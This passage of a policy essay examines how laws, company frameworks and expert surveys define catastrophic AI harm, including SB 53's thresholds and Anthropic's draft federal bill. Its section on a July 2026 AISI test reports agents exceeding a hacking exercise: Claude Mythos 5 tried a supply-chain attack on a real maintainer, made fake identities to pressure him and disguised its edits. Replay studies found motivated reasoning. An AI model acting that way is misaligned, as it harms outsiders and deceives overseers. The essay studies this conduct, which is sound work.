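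The levels are also very wide. Level 4 includes both 600 deaths and 600,000. The financial column has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion, which appeared when Saeri and colleagues raised the threshold for catastrophe after a pilot test. They explain that some of the risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

For each risk in their own field, experts divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to estimate outcomes over the five years to late 2030. In a "business as usual" scenario, with no additional measures against AI risks, their average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. It was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks, 18.0% for the centralisation of power, 16.6% for competitive races between developers or states, and 12.8% for false information.

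The estimates were lower in a second scenario, where governments and organisations make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The estimate for competitive races fell to 7%. Five risks stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. None of the 24 risks fell below 5%.

Experts could count $100 billion of damage from malware as reaching the top level even if few or no people died, so the 21.0% is not the chance that AI weapons and cyberattacks kill more than a million people. Readers also can't combine the 24 figures into a chance that at least one catastrophe happens, because the risks overlap, catastrophes may share causes, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask for a joint estimate.

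The estimates may be too high. The experts specialise in AI risk and have no track record as forecasters, and some of them nominated themselves. Each rated only risks in their own field, which they may be especially worried about. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters did. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%, but one of them defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, so the gap between these figures and the experts' estimates exaggerates the disagreement. The experts may also have rated some risks too low, because a slow decline in employment or trust is harder to picture than a cyberattack.

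The ranking of the worst risks is not very firm either. The top five have average severities between 3.44 and 3.49 on the five-point scale. The 95% confidence interval for catastrophic harm from weapons and cyberattacks runs from 15.1% to 27.5% and overlaps the intervals for the other four.

*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT team's own summary, argues that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be "intolerable" under most established frameworks for governing risk. That is surely right if the 10% is accurate. But HSE's criterion applies to the estimated frequency of a defined accident at a known site, whereas these percentages, as Saeri and colleagues put it, "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". They are decent evidence that informed people consider many AI risks serious and expect ordinary precautions to help. But because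 the experts rated broad types of risk, not individual systems, the percentages are poor evidence for putting a particular system in a particular category.

### Harm that accumulates across many systems

The triage tool's small harms all come from one product. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) considers small harms from many different AI systems that together weaken a society. The paper is about existential risk, the possibility that humanity dies out or suffers an unrecoverable decline.

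On what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive view, the danger is a sudden event, such as a superintelligent system seizing resources in pursuit of its goal and stopping people from switching it off. On the accumulative view, less severe disruptions build up and interact until society is so fragile that another shock causes an irreversible collapse. Chin makes a related distinction between sudden and gradual loss of control over AI.

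Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative view with a scenario set in 2040. AI-generated propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible, insecure household devices give attackers a way in, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of news, and governments busy with their own crises cannot organise a joint response. Regional conflicts grow into wars. The blackout sets off the collapse, but a society without the earlier problems might have recovered from the blackout.

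The scenario is a thought experiment, so it shows how such a collapse could happen but gives no evidence of how likely it is. One objection is that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The example supports the claim that damage spreads quickly, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered. Permanence hardly matters for deciding what counts as societal in scale, because a collapse that lasted ten years would also qualify.

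A more troublesome objection for regulators is that nobody can attribute accumulated harm to any one system. If trust in elections falls over ten years, hundreds of chatbots, recommendation systems and image generators may have contributed, along with politicians, newspapers and a recession. Attribution is even harder when harms interact. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, argues that AI harms such as disinformation and cyberattacks could do far more damage together than the sum of their separate effects. If each would do 10 units of harm alone but the two together do 50, the extra 30 units cannot be attributed to either one.

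Bales acknowledges that anyone who assigns the harm must avoid counting it twice, but holds that the basic point is clear without a method for doing so. That seems correct, because a government can know that the total harm is 50, and act on it, without knowing how to divide it.

Kasirzadeh answers a related objection, that nobody could track or predict so many interacting disruptions, by proposing a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share their data. They would look for signs that the combined damage is nearing a critical threshold, much as financial regulators watch for instability across many banks. Kasirzadeh admits that such monitoring still needs a lot of development, and does not say where the thresholds lie. For harms that arise between AI agents and cannot be traced to any one of them, Chin suggests mapping how the agents interact and analysing threats to the whole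 group.

Another reply is that regulators often limit a contribution to harm without tracing individual injuries. Food regulators restrict lead without proving which meal made a person ill, and governments can limit greenhouse gases (Kasirzadeh's own comparison) without linking a particular flood to a particular power station. But these rules rely on quantities inspectors can measure, such as milligrams of lead or tonnes of carbon dioxide, and there is no agreed unit for how much a chatbot reduces trust in elections.

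The objection is therefore weak against the triage tool, because the hospitals use the same product and pooled records could reveal its effect. It is much stronger against a category that would have to attribute a general loss of trust to individual chatbots. A regulator could still classify a widely used chatbot by its reach, which is easy to measure. But reach indicates only how far a harm could spread, and a spelling checker may have as many users as a system that gives medical advice.

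## Death and damage thresholds in laws and company policies

California, New York and Illinois avoid the problem of attributing gradual harm by regulating only the risk of great harm from a single incident. Their laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, call this "catastrophic risk" and set the same two thresholds: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or property damage above $1 billion. Some AI companies set their own thresholds, a few of them much higher. In October 2026, the states' thresholds appeared in a draft federal bill, where they would limit the government's power to block a model.

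### California's definition

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on September 29, 2025. The law, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will "materially contribute" to harm above either threshold. The harm must also come from a single incident in which the model does one of a few things listed in the law.

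SB 53 requires a risk to be "foreseeable and material" but sets no minimum probability. Its threshold for the number of people harmed is almost the same as in HSE's criterion for chemical sites, but HSE's criterion also sets a limit of 1 in 5,000 a year. A one-in-ten chance is surely material and a one-in-a-billion chance surely isn't, but two careful companies could disagree about one in a thousand.

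The risk can come from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model. Storage matters because thieves could copy a model the developer never released. Use includes running a model only for the developer's own staff.

A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its only cause. If a trained chemist makes a nerve agent, a model that solved a problem the chemist had been stuck on for a year has probably contributed materially, while one that only tidied up the list of supplies probably has not. SB 53 does not define the phrase, so courts would have to decide the cases in between.

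Deaths and serious injuries count toward the same threshold, so 51 serious injuries are enough even if no one dies. Short summaries often leave out the injuries. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a September 2025 analysis of the bill by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes the threshold as "more than 50 deaths" in its synopsis, although it gives the full wording later.

Property can be "tangible or intangible", so stolen money counts, and destroyed data probably does too. Lost business is less clear. Shops would lose many sales in the month-long payments outage, but lost sales may not count as damage to property. According to the committee's analysis, a fall in the value of shares does not count. If it did, a minor but embarrassing incident could legally qualify as a catastrophe because of how investors reacted.

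The single-incident clause excludes the triage tool's 600 deaths, because each is a separate event. It also leaves unclear how to count repeated crimes. If a model acting alone stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies over several months, the $2 billion total would easily exceed the threshold, but only if a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Each theft on its own would fall far below it.

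SB 53 lists three kinds of conduct:

- giving expert-level help to make or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evading the control of the developer or user

A weapons incident can fall within the list even if the model only gives advice and a human does everything else, but cyberattacks and the listed crimes count only if the model acts largely alone. If a hacker directs a model through each stage of an attack on a power grid, the attack probably falls outside the list, regardless of how many people it kills.

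The list also excludes most malfunctions. The legislature mentions risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions" in its findings, but a malfunction qualifies only if the model evades control, commits an unsupervised cyberattack or does something that would be a crime if a person did it. The controller that kills 60 people at the chemical works would not normally meet any of these conditions, even if it were a frontier model.

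The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government, which could include a military operation that kills hundreds of people. It also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, and risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form. This last exclusion is a test of marginal contribution, the harm a model adds beyond what would have happened without it. The public source must be something other than a foundation model (a broadly trained, general-purpose model), so a company cannot excuse its model's answers by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same ones.

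### How California arrived at its numbers

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047 used the term "critical harm", which covered "mass casualties" (without giving a number), damage of at least $500 million, and other grave harms of comparable severity. It would have prohibited companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

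Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the committee's earlier analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* from July 2025, he agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted a solution "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and convened a group of experts to advise on one. SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to put the group's advice into law, mainly by requiring companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks.

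The July version of SB 53 set the thresholds at more than 100 people or more than $1 billion in damage. By September, the number of people had fallen to 50, while the dollar amount had stayed the same. This widened the category, although most other changes were narrowing it. The September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions to opponents, including narrower definitions and the exclusion for public information, but does not include the lower number of people among them.

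Two of the changes in wording probably matter more than the halving of the threshold. The July bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have settled the question of the 2,000 thefts. Legislators then removed "scheme, or course of conduct", and a court might infer that they meant to exclude such campaigns. The July version also covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack. If hackers used a model as an assistant in an attack that killed 150 people, the July version would have covered the attack, but the enacted law probably would not.

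Nothing in this history suggests that anyone calculated the number 50. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, calls the thresholds "a compromise and a tradeoff" between people worried about AI, who want them lower, and industry, which wants them higher, and that seems right. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review SB 53's definitions of frontier models and their developers every year, but not its casualty and damage figures. Inflation will therefore reduce the real value of the $1 billion threshold unless the legislature changes it. At 3% inflation a year, it would be worth about $740 million in today's money after ten years.

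### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, the act used the term "critical harm", which it defined as death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 replaced this with a definition close to California's. In July 2026 the governor of Illinois signed SB 315. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes SB 315's definition as "virtually identical" to the other two.

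| Measure | People killed or seriously injured | Damage | Single incident required? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | "Mass casualties" | At least $500 million | No | Vetoed September 2024 |
| California SB 53, July 2025 draft | More than 100 | More than $1 billion | No, a scheme or course of conduct also counts | Replaced by later text |
| California SB 53, as enacted | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
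| New York RAISE Act, as first passed | At least 100 | At least $1 billion | No | Replaced by the amended act |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 50 | More than $1 billion | Yes | Takes effect January 1, 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

Illinois goes further than the other two states by requiring independent audits, but it applies them to the same category of risk. Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws together form a national standard, because developers offer the same models throughout the country. If so, debatable wording choices in California's law, such as dropping "course of conduct", now affect how companies assess models used nationwide.

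### Fifty people and a billion dollars

To compare the two thresholds, an analyst needs to express deaths in money. US agencies do this with the value of a statistical life, which they use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They estimate this value from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If each of 100,000 people would pay $137 to reduce their chance of death by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation used that figure for 2024.

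If a life is valued at $13.7 million, the $1 billion damage threshold is equivalent to about 73 deaths, while the death threshold is 51. The result changes little with the exact value of a life: it is 77 deaths at $13 million and 71 at $14 million. The two thresholds are therefore fairly close, and the law is somewhat more protective of people than of property.

They match badly for injuries. The Department of Transportation grades injuries on six levels and values one on the third level, "serious", at 10.5% of a life, or about $1.4 million. It would take almost 700 such injuries to equal $1 billion, but SB 53 requires only 51, which are worth about $73 million. (SB 53 does not define "serious injury", and a court might require something worse than the department's third level.)

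The comparison shows that the thresholds don't follow any single scale of severity, so an incident that qualifies may be much less severe than one that doesn't. It doesn't show that the thresholds are wrong, because the value of a statistical life is meant for small risks spread over many people, and a legislature may reasonably care more about 51 badly injured people in one place than about $73 million of broken equipment.

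### An attack just below both thresholds

Suppose a frontier model, acting without human supervision, attacks the computers that control a city's gas network, causing fires that seriously injure 45 people and destroy $900 million of property. The attack is a single incident, an unsupervised cyberattack is on the list, the model contributed materially, and none of the exclusions applies. The harm still falls outside the definition because the injuries do not exceed 50 and the damage does not exceed $1 billion. The thresholds are alternatives, so a court cannot add the injuries to the damage to meet one of them.

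Using the Department of Transportation's values, the injuries add about $65 million, which brings the attack's total harm to $965 million. An attack that seriously injured 51 people and damaged nothing would qualify, with about $73 million of harm. If all 45 victims of the gas fires had died, the total would be about $1.5 billion, but the attack still would not qualify.

A legislature could fix this by adding together the fractions of each threshold that an event reaches. The gas attack reaches 90% of each, for a total of 180%, so a rule covering any total above 100% would include it. However, the rule would explicitly equate one victim with $20 million in damage, which some legislators might be reluctant to defend in public.

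The gap matters less than it seems for a company assessing a model in advance, because SB 53 defines a risk and not an outcome. Before the attack, an assessor could not have known that it would injure exactly 45 people and might have estimated anything from 10 to 200, depending on the weather and the time of day. If injuries to more than 50 people were a realistic possibility, the company should have treated the risk as catastrophic.

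The gap matters more after an attack, when the number of victims is known. But California also requires companies to report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even if the harm falls below the thresholds. If the model had escaped its developer's control before it attacked the gas network, the developer would have had to report the incident even if only one person was injured.

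### Thresholds in company policies

Several developers set their own thresholds before any state did. Companies revise these policies often, so each figure here applies to the version named. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe.

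OpenAI's thresholds are much higher than the states'. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for people and 200 times for money. An attack that killed 500 people would be ten times California's threshold but would not meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025 is closer to the state laws. It focuses on risks of more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. These are the numbers in California's July 2025 draft, but xAI counts only deaths, which makes its threshold for people harder to reach.

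Google DeepMind and Meta described the harm instead of setting a numerical threshold. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* identifies capabilities that could lead to harm on a "severe scale" without saying how many deaths that means. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 describes catastrophic scenarios, such as the spread of a biological weapon, and has the company assess whether a model would make one of them possible. A description avoids arbitrary results like the one in the gas attack, but it leaves the company to judge what is severe, and outsiders will find it hard to show that the company judged wrongly.

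The state laws limit this freedom. Under SB 53, a large developer must publish how it identifies capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk as the law defines it. A company can keep a threshold of thousands of deaths for its own decisions, but its published framework must also cover risks to more than 50 people.

### A threshold that limits the government

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft's definition of catastrophic risk, as quoted in Novara Media's *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), repeats California's almost word for word, including both numerical thresholds and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

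The draft would let the government block a model above these thresholds only if the danger were imminent and officials established that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model beyond human control, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports. The Commerce Department would have to present its evidence to a federal judge in Washington, and no other department or agency could suspend a model, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026).

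The thresholds in the state laws trigger duties. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A large developer must explain how it manages catastrophic risks even if no one has shown that its models pose any. If the threshold is too high, the developer can leave some serious dangers out of its published documents.

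In Anthropic's draft, the same thresholds limit the government's power to block a model. If they are too high, officials with good evidence of a danger to 40 people cannot get an order to block it. The draft also treats uncertain risks differently from SB 53. Suppose an independent evaluator thinks a new model could soon carry out an attack like the one on the gas network, with a 40% chance of more than 50 serious injuries. Under SB 53, the developer should include that risk in its assessment. Under the draft, Commerce would have to defend the 40% estimate in court against the company's lawyers and show that the attack was imminent.

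TechSpot mocks the thresholds by remarking that $999 million of damage and 49 deaths apparently aren't "really a problem". The same complaint could be made about any numerical threshold, even a limit of ten people. The objections to the procedure are more serious. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) points out that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or to the independent evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, objects that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Commerce would presumably describe that harm anyway, since it is the reason for the request, but a judge might give more weight to the factors the law names.

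Hashim compares Anthropic's draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Both bills would override state laws on frontier AI such as SB 53. But Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and it would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model. Calvin concludes that the draft would probably make it harder than it is now to get a court order against a dangerous model.

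Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes. Cimino describes the draft as a translation of the company's existing proposals and says it does not include everything Anthropic would like to see in law. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which sets out those proposals, calls for a power to block models that pose "a significant risk of catastrophic harm" and for safeguards against misuse of that power.

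Cimino argues that a court should apply a meaningful standard to blocking a model, because the power is substantial and somebody has to guard against its abuse. The court could still act quickly in an emergency, as courts can with urgent workplace dangers. Cimino accepts that the standard must not be so high that the government never uses the power when it needs to, and adds that the draft would leave other national security powers and export controls in place.

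Mowshowitz replies that workplace dangers are ordinary, whereas a mistake with a frontier model might be impossible to undo. Even for workplaces, a court can issue a temporary order before the employer has a chance to respond. Mowshowitz would have the government take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards, through a formal process that the company could quickly challenge.

The disagreement depends largely on how bad the worst outcome could be. Suppose a mistaken two-week halt would cost a company and its customers $400 million. If the halt would prevent a $1 billion attack, it is worthwhile only if the chance of the attack is above 40%, so it makes sense to hold a careful hearing first. If the attack could cost $100 billion, the halt is worthwhile once the chance is above 0.4%, a risk that Commerce could hardly prove to a sceptical judge in time. Anthropic's proposals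 are about catastrophes, so the second case seems closer to what a blocking power is for. But a low standard of proof would also make it easier for an administration to punish a company it disliked.

Cimino defends the numbers by saying that Anthropic took them directly from California law, and that they neither remove companies' liability nor restrict the government's other tools. The first point is accurate but weak, because California chose the numbers for a disclosure law, in which falling below the threshold does not limit what the state can stop. The second is hard to reconcile with the clause that bars other agencies from suspending a model, though much would depend on the final wording.

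According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Cimino says it is "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds" but does not propose new ones. Lower thresholds would let Commerce seek an order over a danger to 40 people, but the department would still have to show that the danger was imminent, which could be the harder task if nobody has yet misused the model.

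## What it means for an AI system to be capable of such harm

A threshold such as 50 people or $1 billion defines how large a harm must be but leaves open which AI systems are capable of causing it, because "capable of" has at least four readings. It can mean that the model has the necessary skill, or that the system around the model gives somebody access to that skill. It can also mean that someone is likely to use the skill for harm or the model is inclined to cause harm unprompted. Finally, it can mean that the harm would not happen without the AI.

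### Four readings of "capable of"

The table applies each reading to five invented systems. The harm in question is an attack that takes over a water plant's dosing pumps and seriously injures more than 50 people.

| System | Model has the skill | System gives access | Harmful use is likely | AI makes the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model that can write the attack code but runs only on an offline computer | Yes | No | No | No |
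| The same model, without filters, at 20 security firms vetted by its developer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Free chatbot that writes attack code criminals could copy from a website | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Free chatbot that writes attack code available nowhere else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weaker model that cannot write the code but can run a hacking toolkit for amateurs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

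If a system counts as capable of such harm because it has the necessary skill, only the weaker model is excluded, while a test based on access excludes only the offline system. If harmful use must also be likely, the system used by the security firms is excluded, because their staff have no motive to attack a water plant. If the AI must make the difference to whether the harm occurs, the chatbot whose code is already on a website is excluded too.

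When a weaker model is dangerous because of its toolkit, testing the model alone would miss the danger. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) therefore has assessors look separately at a system's capabilities, its domain knowledge and its affordances, which are roughly what its tools and surroundings allow it to do. The framework borrows from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers estimate the chance of an accident by tracing the sequences of events that could lead to it.

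The case for judging by skill is that access can change quickly. A thief could copy the offline model, or its developer could start selling it. The drawback is that this reading also includes models that will never hurt anyone, and developers get no credit for good safeguards.

The likelihood of harm depends partly on people's choices, such as how many criminals would choose to use the model, and partly on the model itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that policymakers should consider both what a malicious person could ask a model to do and what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and "imperfectly enforced constraints".

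Existing rules combine these readings. The EU's definition of systemic risk includes both skill and reach, while OMB's definition of safety-impacting AI depended on how an agency used a system, no matter how unlikely the harm was. Under California's SB 53, both the likelihood of harm and the model's contribution to it matter. The offline model could still fall under SB 53, but only if theft or another route to harm were a realistic prospect.

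### Failure and misuse

Many descriptions of dangerous AI are based on what happens if a system fails, as in the EU AI Act's description of safety components. This works for the water plant's dosing system. But a definition based only on failure would exclude a chatbot that writes attack code for a criminal, however many people the attack injured, because the chatbot did what its user asked.

One fix is to name misuse as well as malfunction, as SB 53's opening findings do. But a list of dangerous conduct covers only what its drafters thought of or agreed on. SB 53's list omits most industrial malfunctions and most human-directed cyberattacks.

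Another fix is to widen the meaning of failure. In a post on its testing of advanced models, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended, "including respecting the limits it has been given" (AISI, 2026). By that definition, a chatbot that helps a criminal has failed if its developer told it to refuse such requests. But a chatbot cannot break limits its developer never set, so this definition would count the fewest failures for the most careless developers.

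The third fix is to leave out the cause of harm, as OMB's definition and the EU's definition of systemic risk do. This works best for deciding which systems belong in a category, because opening a dam's gates can drown people downstream whether the cause is a fault or sabotage.

Even apart from the cause, it can be unclear whose intentions count in describing what went wrong. The usual definition of a malfunction refers to what the developer "or" user intended, but in misuse their intentions conflict. In a July 2026 test, a model worked hard at the task the user had set, but by means that neither the user nor the developer wanted.

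### The July 2026 test incident

To measure how well AI agents could hack, AISI gave them a simulated computer network and asked them to retrieve a protected piece of data from it. AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. It left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see the models' full ability.

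In ten of the runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions came from nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that others will install. It researched the maintainers of a real open-source project, submitted a malicious change, and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. In another case, an agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge,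 and later agents found and used the accounts it left behind.

The maintainer refused the change. AISI found no resulting harm, but reports that several cases came close to causing it and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. Its security team noticed the activity only on July 28, three days after it began, because one agent had used the anonymity network Tor.

AISI's own choices contributed to the agents going outside the exercise. In some runs, a prompt wrongly implied that the agent could not solve the task within its rules, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These mistakes are only a partial explanation, because in other runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside the exercise.

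AISI connected its agents to the internet on purpose, unlike in the four earlier incidents described in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In those cases, the test environment failed. An evaluation partner told Claude models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet, and the models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

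### What the replays showed

Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated "personas", so it might have made an honest mistake. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this possibility by replaying the incident without a live internet connection.

During long tasks, agents periodically replace the record of their work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and inserted up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, or that the internet was real. They then either let the model continue while another program generated realistic responses to its commands, or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

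After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. They note that such an instruction would normally come from the user or developer, and that it might carry more weight there than in a summary.

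The honest-mistake explanation therefore looks weak. Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated. It often cited a project file containing instructions for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons supported continuing the attack, which Järviniemi and colleagues take as a sign of "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but lacked the training data to check.

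Five of the six other models in the replays also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked, they said an attack would hurt real people. The replays begin mid-attack, so they only show whether a model will stop. To test whether models would start an attack, Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated hacking challenges, each with a legitimate target and a history of failed attempts.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not attacking |
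|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

The two zeros probably mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because an attack looked too difficult, so a more skilled model with the same inclinations might have gone ahead. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because an attack would break the rules or hurt someone. However, the newer Claude models also recognised far more often that they were in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is due to that. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in a test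 in only 2% of samples.

Another reason GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret is that, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included the correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might act differently on a real network, although its attacks broke the rules of the exercise in any case.

### Which reading the incident meets

Mythos 5 had the skill to write malicious code and run a campaign of deception, but not enough to get past one careful maintainer. The incident also does not show that success would have been catastrophic, since that would depend on how many people installed the software and what the code did to their computers. Mythos 5's measured hacking ability is better evidence on that point than this one attempt.

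Under the access reading, the answer depends on which system an assessor considers. The public could not buy AISI's combination of open internet access and disabled filters, so an assessor who considered only the commercial product could reasonably answer no. But AISI's agents did reach real people from inside a laboratory, and AISI warns that capable agents may cause harm in research settings where they have privileged access. An assessment of access should therefore include every place where a model runs, including the developer's own offices.

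The incident most clearly shows capability in the sense of inclination. Mythos 5 repeatedly attacked an outsider without being asked to, both in the original test and in the simulations. However, the evidence comes only from difficult hacking exercises, and a model that behaves this way when it is stuck on a hacking problem may behave quite differently when it is booking flights.

The last reading gives an odd result when a model acts on its own initiative. Mythos 5 used methods familiar to human hackers, so it may have added little to what a determined criminal could do. But no criminal was planning to attack that maintainer in July 2026, so without Mythos 5 there would almost certainly have been no attack. In such cases the right comparison is with nothing happening, and even ordinary skills can make a large difference.

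It is doubtful that SB 53 would cover a similar test with a worse outcome. The risk has to come from the developer's own work with the model, and the law's definition of "deploy" excludes supplying a model mainly for evaluation. For the law to apply, a court would have to treat an outside institute's test as part of Anthropic's development work.

### Marginal contribution

A system's marginal contribution, the harm it adds, depends on what it is compared with. Suppose 200 criminal groups try to take over water plants each year. Without AI, 1% of them succeed, so there are two successful attacks. A new model raises the success rate to 4%, or eight successful attacks. Police might find that criminals used the model in all eight, but its marginal contribution is six, because two would have succeeded without it.

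The choice of baseline can decide whether a model counts as dangerous. Suppose that rival AI models are already on the market, and that seven groups a year would succeed with their help. The new model still adds six attacks compared with a world where criminals have only the open internet, but it adds just one compared with a world that has the rival models.

The argument for including other AI models is that they are already available. If a regulator blocked the new model, criminals would switch to its rivals, and the block would prevent one attack a year instead of six. A company could fairly complain about bearing the whole burden of a rule that prevented so few attacks.

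But this baseline lets risk build up unnoticed. Suppose six companies release models one after another, and each release adds one successful attack per year. Every company can truthfully report a marginal contribution of one attack a year, while the yearly total climbs from two to eight. The problem is worse if the last two models are equally capable, because removing either one would prevent no attacks, so each would have a marginal contribution of zero.

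SB 53's exclusion for public information uses the open internet as its baseline, since other foundation models do not count as sources. This avoids the problem of the six companies, but the separation between public sources and model output may not last. If someone posts a chatbot's instructions for an attack on a website, the website is arguably a public source that isn't a foundation model. The exclusion also applies only to information, so it would not cover a model that carried out the attack itself, even if a public manual explained how.

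OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 uses both baselines. It measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection, subject to conditions such as a public acknowledgement. Using both baselines seems right. The older one is better for deciding which models need assessment, because it treats equally dangerous models alike, while the newer one is better for estimating what restricting a single model would achieve. This leaves open whether companies should be free to lower their own safeguards on that basis, since each relaxation then becomes part of the next company's baseline.

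### Proxies for an unknown capability

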